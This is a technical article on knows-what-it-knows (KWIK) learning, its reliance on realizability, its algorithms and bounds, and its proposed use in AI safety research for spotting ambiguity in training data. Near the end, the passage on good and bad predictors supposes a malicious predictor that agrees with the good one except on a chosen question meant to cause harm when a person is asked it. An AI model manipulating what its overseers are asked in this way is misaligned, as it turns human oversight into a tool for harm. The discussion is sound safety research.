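# Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning and its reliance on the realizability assumption

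## What a knows-what-it-knows learner must do

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a mathematical model of machine learning in which a program must answer each question accurately or say "I don't know", and may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the model for programs whose own actions determine what data they see. AI safety researchers later took it up because a program that can tell when its training has left a question open could ask a person instead of guessing.

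The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is on the list of candidate rules that the learner starts with. Learning theorists call this condition realizability. Textbook problems are designed to meet it, but it is hard to check for a concept that people use without being able to define.

### The protocol

Inputs come from a set X and outputs from a set Y. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of candidate rules the learner considers, each a function from X to Y. The target, h*, is the rule that produces the correct outputs. The symbol ⊥ stands for the answer "I don't know".

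A run then goes as follows:

1. The learner and its environment both know H and two numbers, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks a target h* from H and keeps it hidden.
3. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
5. After ⊥, the learner observes the correct output, called the label. After a prediction it observes nothing. The run returns to step 3.

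Li and colleagues treat the environment as an adversary in steps 2 and 3, meaning that the guarantee must hold for the worst possible target and sequence of inputs.

The label may be noisy. In the simplest case, the learner sees h*(x) exactly. In another, h*(x) is the probability of an event, and the learner sees only whether the event happened. For example, a forecaster who wants to know the chance of rain on a certain kind of day sees only whether it rained. In a third, the learner sees h*(x) plus random error that averages out to zero. Noise is the reason for the two numbers in step 1. A learner that has seen finitely many flips of a coin can estimate its bias only to within some margin, and an unlucky streak may push the estimate outside that margin.

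A KWIK learner makes two promises about such a run:

- **Accuracy.** With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run satisfies |ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ ε.
- **Few don't-knows.** The number of times the learner outputs ⊥ is at most B(ε, δ), a limit known as the KWIK bound.

The first promise applies to the whole run, so a single prediction that misses by more than ε makes the run a failure. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty may contain such a prediction, however long the run is. The bound B must not depend on the length of the run either. Ideally, it grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the size of H.

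Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a program can avoid errors by always outputting ⊥ or avoid ⊥ by always guessing. A learner can meet both only if the labels it has collected determine the answers for inputs it has not yet seen.

### Why the inputs are adversarial

The KWIK model grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial which actions bring reward. Such an agent has to decide when to explore and when to use what it has already learned. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave an algorithm that makes this decision using a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action, each marked "known" or "unknown". All entries start as unknown, and the agent assumes that an unknown entry gives the largest possible reward. It then plans as if its table were true. Once it has tried an entry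 often enough, it marks the entry known and replaces the optimistic assumption about where the action leads with the frequencies it has observed.

The optimism does the exploring. If the best plan under the table runs through unknown entries, the agent goes there and learns something. If the plan stays among known entries, the estimates along it are good, and since the table overrates everything else, the plan must be close to the best available. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent gets within 2ε of the best achievable average reward after a polynomial number of steps. (The comparison is with policies that settle down to their long-run average within a given time, and that time enters the polynomial.)

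The proof depends heavily on the marks being correct. An agent that wrongly marks an entry as known may keep basing its plans on the wrong value and never collect the data that would correct it. Li and colleagues asked what a learning algorithm must guarantee for this style of exploration to work when the agent generalises from one input to another instead of keeping a table of separate entries. Their answer was the KWIK guarantees. The learner outputs ⊥ where the table would have marked an entry "unknown", and the agent can be optimistic about those inputs in the same way.

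*Knows What It Knows: A Framework for Self-Aware Learning* illustrates the danger of guessing with a small navigation problem. Three paths lead from a start to a goal. Each stretch of path is labeled with three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights everywhere. The agent knows the map and its labels but not the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. On its first trip it takes the middle path, which has the fewest stretches, and finds that a stretch labeled [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and a stretch labeled [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The whole trip costs 13.

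An ordinary regression method now finds that weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit perfectly. These weights predict a cost of 14 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom. The agent therefore takes the middle path again, sees exactly the costs it predicted, and keeps taking that path forever. The top path costs only 12, but the agent never learns this because its wrong prediction keeps it away from the only stretches that could correct it.

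A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. The bottom path contains a stretch marked [0, 1, 1], which the agent has never crossed. But [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, and the bottom path must cost 14, even though the agent does not yet know all the weights. The top path contains stretches marked [0, 0, 1]. No combination of the observed stretches gives that vector, so the learner outputs ⊥. The agent provisionally assumes a cost of zero, tries the top path, and learns that the cost is zero. It can then solve for all three weights. On every trip, such an agent either takes a cheapest path or observes a stretch whose cost it could not have computed from earlier ones. Since there are only three weights, it can take a worse path at most three times.

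This example also shows why the definition lets an adversary choose the inputs. The learner's inputs depend on where the agent goes, which depends on its plan, which depends on the learner's earlier predictions. The algorithm's designer cannot know the resulting distribution of inputs in advance, and it shifts each time the learner improves. A guarantee that holds for every sequence of inputs covers whatever sequence the agent produces.

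### PAC learning, mistake bounds and reliable learning

KWIK builds on two older models of learning. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The learner receives a batch of labelled examples and then must produce a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule must be right on all but a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by how often they occur. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced the mistake-bound model, in which an adversary picks the inputs and the learner must predict on every one, finding out when it was wrong. The guarantee in this model is a limit on the total number of mistakes.

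Li and colleagues describe KWIK as combining the mistake-bound model's adversarial inputs with PAC's ban on mistakes after training. The comparison with PAC is loose, because a PAC rule may be badly wrong on rare inputs, and ε limits the total probability of those inputs. In KWIK, ε limits the error of each answer, however rare the input.

Neither older model is enough for the agent on the three paths. A PAC guarantee covers inputs like those in the training batch, but an agent that changes its route starts to see different inputs. A mistake bound still holds when the route changes, but it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong, and the last mistake may come arbitrarily late. It also assumes that the learner finds out about its errors, which doesn't happen when an agent overestimates the cost of a path and therefore avoids it.

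An explicit "I don't know" is older than KWIK. Rivest and Sloan (1988) added it to PAC learning in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only on instances of the concept and "no" only on non-instances. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also require the algorithm to be useful: with probability at least 1 − δ, the program it produces outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Their running example is the tax authorities' definition of a dependent. A taxpayer who has learned the concept from ordinary cases may never have met an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. This case is so improbable that a PAC learner may get it wrong, but a reliable learner has to get it right or answer "I don't know".

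Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, cite Rivest and Sloan's work as an earlier form of the KWIK idea. Rivest and Sloan replaced the errors that PAC learning tolerates with don't-knows, and Li and colleagues made a similar change to the mistake-bound model.

| Model | Who picks the inputs | When labels arrive | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
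| PAC | A fixed, unknown distribution | Before the predictions | The share of inputs with a wrong answer |
| Reliable and useful learning | A fixed, unknown distribution | Before the predictions | The share of inputs with "I don't know"; no wrong answers |
| Mistake bound | An adversary | After a mistake | The number of wrong answers |
| KWIK | An adversary | After ⊥ | The number of ⊥s; no answer off by more than ε, except with probability δ |

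KWIK is more demanding than the mistake-bound and PAC models. A KWIK algorithm becomes a mistake-bound algorithm with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would output ⊥, since at worst every guess is wrong. A mistake-bound algorithm can in turn be converted into a PAC algorithm. Converting a mistake-bound algorithm into a KWIK algorithm, however, can make the bound much larger.

A combination lock shows why. Suppose exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones opens it, and the learner must say whether each string does. Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is very easy in the mistake-bound model, because a learner can say "no" every time until its first mistake reveals the code. A KWIK learner cannot say "no" to a new string until it knows the code, because that string might open the lock. In the worst case, it outputs ⊥ on 2ⁿ − 1 strings, or 1,048,575 when n = 20, before it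 can be sure of the last one.

Li and colleagues report a gap similar to the lock's for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "yes if this and this and this all hold". With n conditions to choose from, a learner that is allowed errors can master a conjunction with n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to output ⊥ a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). So a ban on errors can force a learner to output ⊥ very many times even when everything the model assumes is true.

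### Realizability

Suppose someone new to a street wants to predict when the bin lorry comes, and considers seven rules, one for each day of the week, such as "the lorry comes every Monday". If the lorry comes every Thursday, the target is among the seven rules and the problem is realizable. If it comes every second Thursday, all seven rules are false and the hypothesis class is misspecified. In either case, after the newcomer sees one Thursday collection, only the Thursday rule still fits. It predicts a collection the following Thursday, and no remaining rule predicts otherwise.

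Li and colleagues call their setting "realizable", meaning "we assume the target function is in the hypothesis class". Step 2 of the protocol includes this assumption by letting the environment choose any target in H. The navigation example also depends on it. The agent could deduce a cost of 2 for a stretch it had never crossed only because cost really was a weighted sum of the three numbers. If every stretch whose first number is zero also had a toll, the agent would make the same deduction from the same data and be equally certain of a wrong answer.

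Reliable learning already relied on the realizability assumption. Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps a list of every formula that fits its examples and answers only when all of them agree. They argue that this answer must be correct because the true formula is known to be on the list. KWIK's most basic algorithm, which answers when all the surviving hypotheses agree, depends on the same argument.

The two promises depend on realizability differently. In a remark attached to the protocol, Li and colleagues say that the limit on ⊥ should hold even when the target lies outside H, although the outputs "need not be accurate in this case". This is awkward for anyone who wants the learner as a safeguard, because a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong must start answering once it has used up its allowance of ⊥, and the definition does not constrain those answers.

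The 2008 paper lists this difficulty as its fourth and last open problem and describes it as of particular interest for applying the framework to real data. The problem reads, in part: "How can KWIK be adapted to apply in the unrealizable setting". *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the hypothesis class to miss the target by a limited amount. It shows that a learner of this kind still supports efficient exploration, but that learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems.

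## How the algorithms decide when they know

The agent on the three paths considered every set of weights that fit its data to work out which costs the data determined. All KWIK algorithms similarly keep track of which hypotheses are still possible and answer when those hypotheses agree closely enough on the current input. The details depend on whether H is finite and whether the labels are noisy. In every case, the proof of accuracy assumes that H contains the target.

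### Finite hypothesis classes

Li and colleagues call the simplest version the enumeration algorithm. It works for any finite H with noise-free labels. The algorithm maintains the version space, which is the set of hypotheses in H that fit every label seen so far. At the start, this is the whole of H. On each input x, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes what each hypothesis in the version space predicts for x.
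2. If the predictions are all the same, it outputs that shared prediction.
3. If they differ, it outputs ⊥, observes the label, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

The algorithm keeps both KWIK promises. The target fits every label, so the algorithm never deletes it. When all hypotheses in the version space agree, the target is among them, so their shared prediction is correct. The algorithm outputs ⊥ only when at least two surviving hypotheses disagree. The label can match only one of their predictions, so the algorithm deletes at least one hypothesis each time. Since the target always survives, the algorithm outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

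The 2008 paper's example is a bar with n regular patrons, one of whom is an instigator and another a peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there, unless the peacemaker is there too. The owner sees who has come in and wants to predict whether there will be a fight, but does not know who the two people are. Each way of assigning the two roles is one hypothesis, so H has n(n − 1) members. With ten patrons, that makes 90 hypotheses and at most 89 ⊥s. An algorithm that only memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might need 1,024 ⊥s, one for every possible group. With twenty patrons, the two limits are 379 and 1,048,576.

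Suppose there are only four patrons, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, and therefore twelve hypotheses. If all four are in, the owner can predict a quiet night because the peacemaker must be among them. On the first night that only Ann and Bob come, the owner has to say "I don't know". If a fight breaks out, the instigator must be Ann or Bob and the peacemaker Cal or Dee, which leaves four hypotheses. Then Ann and Cal come. The hypothesis that Ann starts fights and Dee stops them predicts a fight, and the other three predict peace, so the owner says "I don't know" again. If the night is quiet, the owner can eliminate only the Ann-and-Dee hypothesis.

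Now Cal and Dee come in together for the first time. In all three surviving hypotheses the instigator is Ann or Bob, so the owner can predict peace without knowing which of the two it is. The owner might say ⊥ a third time on a night with only Ann and Dee. A fight that night would mean that Ann starts the fights and Cal stops them, and the owner would have learned this with three ⊥s out of a possible eleven.

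Enumeration is slow when H is large, because the algorithm has to evaluate every surviving hypothesis on every input. It also does not work on an infinite class. Some infinite classes are still easy to learn, because a few labels are enough to determine the target.

### Infinite classes with structure

In another of the 2008 paper's examples, the target gives the distance from each point in the plane to one hidden point. After the first ⊥, the hidden point must lie on a circle around the first input. After the second, the learner has two circles, which cross in at most two places. It cannot yet tell which crossing is the hidden point, but it can answer for any input on the line through the first two inputs, because every point on that line is equally far from both crossings. An input off the line leads to a third ⊥, and the third circle shows which crossing is the hidden point. Three ⊥s are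 therefore enough, even though the hidden point could be in infinitely many places.

If an adversary shows only inputs on the line, the learner never finds out where the point is, but its answers are still correct on every input it receives. KWIK learning requires correct answers, and the learner can often give them before it has identified the target.

A similar method works for linear functions. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers and the output is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The learner stores every input on which it has output ⊥, together with its label. If a new input is a linear combination of the stored ones, the same combination of their labels gives the answer. Otherwise the learner outputs ⊥.

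The navigation problem shows why this is the same idea as enumeration. After the first trip, the agent has seen that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The version space consists of every set of weights that gives these costs, which are 1, 2 − t and t for any number t. These hypotheses all give the same prediction for [0, 1, 1], since (2 − t) + t = 2, but their predictions for [0, 0, 1] differ because they equal t. Linear algebra lets the agent check whether the hypotheses agree without listing infinitely many of them.

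Each ⊥ adds an input that was not a combination of the earlier ones. Since each input is a list of d numbers, there can be at most d such inputs, so the KWIK bound is d. The bound does not depend on how many different inputs there are or how long the run lasts.

### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, a single observation no longer refutes a hypothesis, because a fair coin and a heavily biased one can both come up heads. The learner therefore has to collect enough observations to make a wrong conclusion unlikely.

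The simplest case has only one input. A coin comes up heads with unknown probability p, and the learner has to predict p to within ε. The coin-learning algorithm outputs ⊥ on the first T rounds, observes a flip each time, and from then on predicts the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the required T. It limits the probability that the share of heads in T flips misses p by more than ε to at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound:

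B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

For an error of at most 0.05 with probability 95%, this comes to 738 ⊥s. Reducing the permitted error to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445. Raising the probability to 99.9% while keeping the error at 0.05 has a much smaller effect, only about doubling the number, to 1,521. If the learner could observe p directly, one ⊥ would be enough.

Linear functions with noisy labels are harder because an adversary may never show the same input twice, so the learner has to combine labels from different inputs and work out how reliable the combination is. Li and colleagues cite an algorithm by Strehl and Littman with a KWIK bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) gives a simpler algorithm that lowers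 this bound by a factor on the order of d²/log² d.

Their algorithm replaces the yes-or-no test of the noise-free case with a measure of how well past inputs cover a new one. It uses a d × d matrix, Q, which records how well past inputs cover each direction. Q starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. When an input x arrives, the algorithm computes the length of Qx. If x is at right angles to every stored input, Qx equals x. If x has length 1 and the algorithm has stored x itself 99 times and nothing else, Qx is a hundredth as long as x. The algorithm answers if the length of Qx is below a threshold α₀. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, observes the label and updates Q.

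A prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The stored labels are noisy, and starting Q as the identity has the same effect as adding a made-up observation of zero output in each of the d basic directions, which pulls the estimates towards zero. Walsh and colleagues show that both errors are small, with high probability, when Qx is short.

The number of ⊥s is limited because the sum of the entries on Q's diagonal starts at d, always stays above zero, and falls by at least α₀²/2 with every ⊥, provided that inputs have length at most 1. The algorithm can therefore output ⊥ at most 2d/α₀² times. Keeping the error below ε requires the threshold α₀ to shrink roughly like ε², so the number of ⊥s grows roughly like d/ε⁴. (The full bound also depends on the size of the true weights.) The proof resembles the noise-free one, except that it takes many ⊥s, rather than one, to use up each of the d possible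 directions.

No general method turns a noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that tolerates noise. The 2008 paper lists finding one as an open problem, and the noisy version of the hidden-point problem had no known bound at the time.

### Combining learners

A designer may not know which kind of rule is the right one. Perhaps the target is a linear function, or perhaps it is a distance from a hidden point. The union algorithm handles this by running one KWIK learner for each of k candidate classes. It requires noise-free labels and treats the learners much as enumeration treats hypotheses:

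- If any learner outputs ⊥, the union algorithm outputs ⊥ too and passes the label to the learners that need it.
- If all the learners give the same answer, the union algorithm gives that answer.
- If two learners give different answers, the union algorithm outputs ⊥.

Whenever the algorithm sees a label, it removes every learner that predicted something else. Each ⊥ either comes from one of the learners or leads to the removal of at least one of them. If learner i has a KWIK bound of Bᵢ, the algorithm therefore outputs ⊥ at most B₁ + … + Bₖ + (k − 1) times.

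Li and colleagues give an example in which inputs and outputs are single numbers. One learner assumes that the output is the distance from the input x to a hidden number c, and the other assumes that the points lie on a straight line. The first two inputs are 2 and 8. Neither learner can predict their labels, which are 2 and 4. From these labels, the first learner computes that c = 4, the only number at those distances from 2 and 8. The second computes that the line has slope 1/3 and intercept 4/3. For the third input, 1, the first learner predicts 3 and the second predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the union algorithm outputs ⊥. It then receives the label 3 and removes the straight-line learner.

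The straight-line learner followed its rules correctly but gave a wrong answer instead of ⊥, because its class did not contain the target. The union algorithm avoided the error only because another learner had the right class and gave a different answer. Combining learners therefore still requires one class that contains the target, but only one. The proof also shows why the definition of KWIK learning limits the number of ⊥s even when a learner's class does not contain the target. All but one of the classes may be wrong, and the total above is valid only if the learners with wrong classes also keep to their limits.

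With noisy labels, the union algorithm might remove the right learner because of one unlucky observation. The noisy union algorithm, for targets that are probabilities, requires more evidence before removing a learner. With two learners, it runs each at an accuracy of ε/4. If their predictions differ by at most ε, it answers with the midpoint. One of the two predictions is within ε/4 of the truth and at most ε/2 from the midpoint, so the answer is off by at most 3ε/4.

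If the predictions differ by more than ε, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and observes whether the event happened (1 or 0). It then adds to each learner's score the squared difference between its prediction and the observation. Predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. For example, if the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 a day, and a forecast of 30% has one of 0.37. The worse forecast may score lower on a single day, but over enough days it will almost certainly have the higher total. After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) disagreements, the algorithm can remove the learner with the higher score.

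Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, studied the case of many learners. They imagine a newcomer who wants to know which of a town's k weather forecasters to trust. Each forecaster announces a chance of rain in the morning, and by evening the newcomer knows whether it rained. Their algorithm compares the forecasters in pairs, using only days on which the two differ noticeably, and drops one of the pair once the evidence is strong enough. This avoids estimating the chance of rain separately for every kind of day, which would take a number of ⊥s that grows with the number of kinds of day. If the forecasts are given and the newcomer only has to choose among them, the number of ⊥s is at most on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ). If the forecasters are themselves KWIK learners, their own ⊥s are added to this number.

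Diuk and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They arrange the inputs so that the learner has to eliminate the wrong forecasters one at a time. Each elimination is as hard as finding out which of two slot machines pays more, a problem with a known minimum number of trials. The number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of forecasters. This requirement does not apply to a method that always predicts and only tries not to do much worse than the best forecaster in hindsight, but such a method gives no warning when its prediction may be wrong.

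### Exploration and bandits

These rules are enough to rebuild the table that R-max uses. Suppose an environment has n situations and m actions. Each action in each situation has some probability of leading to each of the n situations, which makes n²m probabilities. An agent can run a separate coin learner for each one. It gives each of these k = n²m learners a failure probability of δ/k, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. Adding up their bounds gives a total on the order of (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ) ⊥s.

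The KWIK framework lets an agent replace the table with any other KWIK learner and explore with the same optimism. A plan that is far from optimal has a fair chance of reaching an input on which the learner outputs ⊥, so the limit on ⊥s also limits how often the agent can follow a poor plan. Walsh and colleagues state that an agent built around a KWIK learner will, with high probability, take at most a polynomial number of suboptimal actions.

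One experiment tested the new regression algorithm on a simulated stock market with three sectors and two stocks in each. The agent could see only its total reward and had to work out how much each holding contributed. Each method had 20 runs of 250 steps. The two agents that used the new algorithm learned good policies fastest. An agent that used a table took far longer. One that used ordinary regression and occasionally acted at random failed to find the correct model, the kind of failure that motivated KWIK learning.

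Diuk and colleagues used the same market to test a harder task, in which the agent also had to discover which variables influence which. They treated each candidate set of influences as a forecaster. Averaged over ten runs, the agent earned about as much as one that knew the structure from the start, and any difference was within the margin of error.

Abernethy, Amin and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning*, extended the method to bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Their main example is a search engine that chooses an advertisement for each query. There are too many queries and advertisements to try every combination, so the program has to generalise. Their extension assumes that two things exist: a KWIK learner for the payoffs, and a search procedure that can find a nearly optimal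 action for any single query if it can look up approximate payoffs.

The program cannot try out several advertisements on the same query, so it lets the KWIK learner supply the payoffs that the search procedure requests. If the learner can answer all of these requests, the program takes the action that the search recommends. If the learner outputs ⊥ for some action, the program stops the search, takes that action, and gives the observed payoff to the learner. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the average loss per round compared with always choosing the best action is at most

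B(ε, δ)/T + ε + δ

after T rounds. The first term covers the rounds that the program spent on ⊥, the second covers small errors in its predictions, and the third covers the chance that the learner fails. If B is 10,000 and ε and δ are both 0.02, the average loss over a million rounds is at most 0.05.

Abernethy and colleagues also asked whether a less demanding kind of learner would be enough. They constructed a class of payoff functions that an efficient learner can predict with an average error that shrinks to zero, even on adversarial inputs, provided that it receives the correct output after every prediction. The search procedure also works on this class, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves the corresponding bandit problem. A low average error is not enough because the program never receives the payoffs of the actions it does not choose. The strictness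 of KWIK learning therefore has a practical benefit, at least for problems in which feedback depends on the program's choices.

### The cost of never being wrong

That strictness makes some very simple classes impractical to learn. The clearest example is the combination lock, which can require 2ⁿ − 1 ⊥s. Learning theorists call its hypothesis class the singletons, because each hypothesis maps only one n-bit string to "yes". The class has 2ⁿ hypotheses, so enumeration reaches its limit of |H| − 1 ⊥s, and no KWIK algorithm can do better.

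Conjunctions are hard for the same reason, since they contain a smaller lock. Divide n conditions into n/2 pairs, and suppose the adversary shows only the 2^(n/2) inputs on which exactly one condition in each pair holds. For each of these inputs, the conjunction of the conditions that hold on it gives "yes" on that input and "no" on all the others. The conjunction of all n conditions gives "no" on every one. So even after a long series of "no" labels, the learner cannot rule out a "yes" on the next new input. With 40 conditions, it may have to output ⊥ more than a million times.

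The order of the inputs matters too. Sayedi and colleagues consider intervals that start at zero and end at an unknown whole number a between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1. The learner has to say whether each number it receives is in the interval. If it could choose the numbers itself, it could ask about the middle candidate each time, discard half of the remaining candidates, and find a after n questions. But in KWIK learning an adversary chooses the numbers, and it can start with the largest, which only the longest interval contains. A "no" then eliminates only one candidate, and the adversary can move on to the next largest number. For n = 20, the learner may need 1,048,575 ⊥s to find a, compared with 20 questions if it chose the numbers itself.

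The paper shows that this happens whenever every group of two or more hypotheses has some input on which exactly one member disagrees with all the rest. An adversary can then make the learner eliminate its hypotheses one at a time, so no KWIK algorithm can guarantee fewer than |H| − 1 ⊥s. A learner that is allowed a few mistakes can output ⊥ far fewer times, but it no longer meets the KWIK definition.

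### Larger hypothesis classes

A designer who doubts that H contains the target can add hypotheses. This makes realizability more likely, but it usually also increases the number of questions.

How many more ⊥s this adds depends on the structure of the class. Suppose the agent on the three paths suspects a toll on every stretch whose first number is zero. It can allow for this by adding a fourth number to each label, which is 1 if the toll would apply and 0 if not. The stretch labelled [0, 1, 1] becomes [0, 1, 1, 1]. The stretches the agent has crossed become [1, 1, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 0, 0], which can't be combined to give the new label, so the agent outputs ⊥ where it would previously have deduced a cost of 2. This prevents a mistake if there is a toll, but if there isn't, the agent has asked about something it could have worked out under its original assumptions. The limit rises only from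 three ⊥s to four.

The number of ⊥s is still modest for much richer linear classes. Abernethy and colleagues use a model in which every feature of a web user can interact with every feature of an advertisement. With d features on each side, the model has d² weights, or 10,000 when d = 100. The class is infinite, but a learner with noise-free labels would need at most 10,000 ⊥s.

Classes without such structure have higher limits on the number of ⊥s. If the bar owner suspects that there may be two peacemakers, either of whom can stop a fight, ten patrons give 450 hypotheses instead of 90, and the enumeration limit rises from 89 to 449. The number of hypotheses also grows when an agent has to discover which variables influence which. Diuk and colleagues assume that each variable depends on at most D others, and they treat every set of D variables as a separate candidate. With 20 variables,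 D = 3 gives 1,140 candidates and D = 4 gives 4,845. Raising D from 3 to 4 therefore multiplies the number of candidates by more than four, and the limit on ⊥s by at least as much.

These are worst-case figures, and a real environment may require fewer ⊥s. In the four-patron example, the owner needed only three of a possible eleven. But a designer who wants the guarantee has to plan for the worst case, and that limit can be hard to find. In 2008 there was no known measure of a class's complexity that could be used to calculate its KWIK bound, and Li and colleagues listed this as another open problem. Five years later, Abernethy and colleagues described noisy linear regression as the richest problem for which anyone had a KWIK algorithm.

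A designer can guarantee realizability by letting H contain every function from inputs to outputs. Whatever labels the learner has seen, the surviving hypotheses then cover every possible output for any new input. The learner therefore outputs ⊥ on every new input and can answer only when an input repeats. For the bar with ten patrons, that means up to 1,024 ⊥s, as many as memorising the outcome for every group would take.

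## Why safety researchers proposed it for spotting ambiguity

Li and colleagues wanted a learner that could guide exploration. Safety researchers suggested that an AI system could also output ⊥ when its training had not settled what people meant. Soares and Fallenstein describe this problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of highly capable AI. They argue that nobody can write out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine can use, even for simple tasks, because intentions are vague and depend on context. A system would have to learn them from examples, as an image classifier learns to recognise cats without a written rule.

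Training examples can leave out something important. Suppose the programmers label many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of needless suffering "bad". Soares and Fallenstein point out that the simplest rule that fits these labels may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy. A system that learned this rule might build large numbers of smiling animatronic dolls. Every human-shaped thing in the training scenes was a human, so the labels contain no information about dolls.

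They call the task of finding such gaps "ambiguity identification". The system should work out which features the training data cover poorly and ask its operators about them. It also needs some sense of which gaps matter. The training scenes may not show whether people care about a breeze, but a system can guess, without a deep understanding of psychology, that people care more about whether the smiling figures are human.

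*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a later MIRI agenda, lists spotting ambiguity as the first of its eight research topics. It calls the topic inductive ambiguity identification, where induction means generalising from examples, and discusses KWIK learning as one approach.

### The tank parable

They illustrate this with a parable from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does so well, after so little training, that the researchers become suspicious. They look at the pictures again and find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

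The tank story may not be true, but the same kind of mistake happens in laboratories. The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. His laboratory had prepared the slides for different types on different days, so the bubbles in them differed in size, and the classifier was using bubble size to tell the types apart.

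Nothing in the army's pictures shows that the network is wrong, because both rules fit all of them. A better classifier would recognise that it has never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask. A KWIK learner does this if its hypothesis class contains both rules:

| Picture | "Tank type" rule | "Brightness" rule | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tank, cloudy | US | US | US |
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
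| US tank, sunny | US | Soviet | ⊥ |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | US | ⊥ |

When a bright picture of a US tank arrives, the two rules disagree and the learner outputs ⊥. A person labels the picture "US", which eliminates the brightness rule. The learner can then classify a Soviet tank under cloud without asking.

An ordinary classifier tends to settle on the simplest boundary that separates its examples, and brightness is a very simple one. The KWIK learner keeps both rules until a label eliminates one of them. It only has to detect that the two rules give different answers, which is much easier than detecting that the weather in the training pictures was unusual. However, this depends on somebody having supplied the right rules.

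### Why active learning was not enough

Taylor and colleagues were looking for unusually strong guarantees, such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They had in mind systems in which one small error could be catastrophic, and they cite KWIK learning as a precedent for guarantees of this kind. (KWIK does not actually promise that the questions will stop by a given date, since the last may come arbitrarily late.)

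The researchers considered several other methods. A Bayesian classifier assigns probabilities to different settings of its parameters. It could become uncertain about the bright US tank if one of its variables tracked how much light levels matter, but in practice it is hard to make sure that a classifier has the right variables. Standard neural networks are often overconfident. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases, which allows too many errors for the researchers' purpose.

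The closest method is active learning, in which a learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and chooses examples for a person to label so as to rule some of them out. It might search a collection of unlabelled photographs, find a US tank in sunshine, and request a label for it before anyone uses the system. Taylor and colleagues object that the guarantees for such methods usually assume either that the hypothesis class is very simple or that the inputs during use are independent draws from a distribution the system could already sample during training.

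Using the system can itself make the second assumption fail. In the agenda's example, the Soviets learn that the classifier is in use and start disguising their tanks as American ones. Spammers similarly change their messages in response to spam filters. A KWIK guarantee still holds after this kind of change because it covers any sequence of inputs, including one that an enemy picks. However, the hypothesis class must contain a rule that classifies both undisguised and disguised tanks correctly. A rule based on turret markings would fit the old photographs perfectly but misclassify the disguised tanks.

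KWIK appealed to safety researchers because it needs no assumption about where the inputs come from, asks a person only finitely many questions and, under certain conditions, makes no critical errors. Some forms of online active learning also relax the assumption about inputs, but Taylor and colleagues did not see how to apply them to ambiguity.

### One good predictor among many

Active learning has another weakness if some of the hypotheses are dangerous. This came up when Taylor and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, discussed systems that act on predictions of what a person would say. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Taylor supposes that a designer has n programs that predict a person's answers. The designer knows that one is good but not which one, and the rest may be arbitrarily bad.

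Christiano had suggested looking for questions on which the predictors disagree and asking the person those. Taylor worries that a malicious predictor could then influence what the person is asked. It could agree with the good predictor on everything except one strange question, chosen because asking it would do harm.

Taylor's alternative works much like KWIK learning. Questions arrive in a stream, and the system deals with each before it sees the next:

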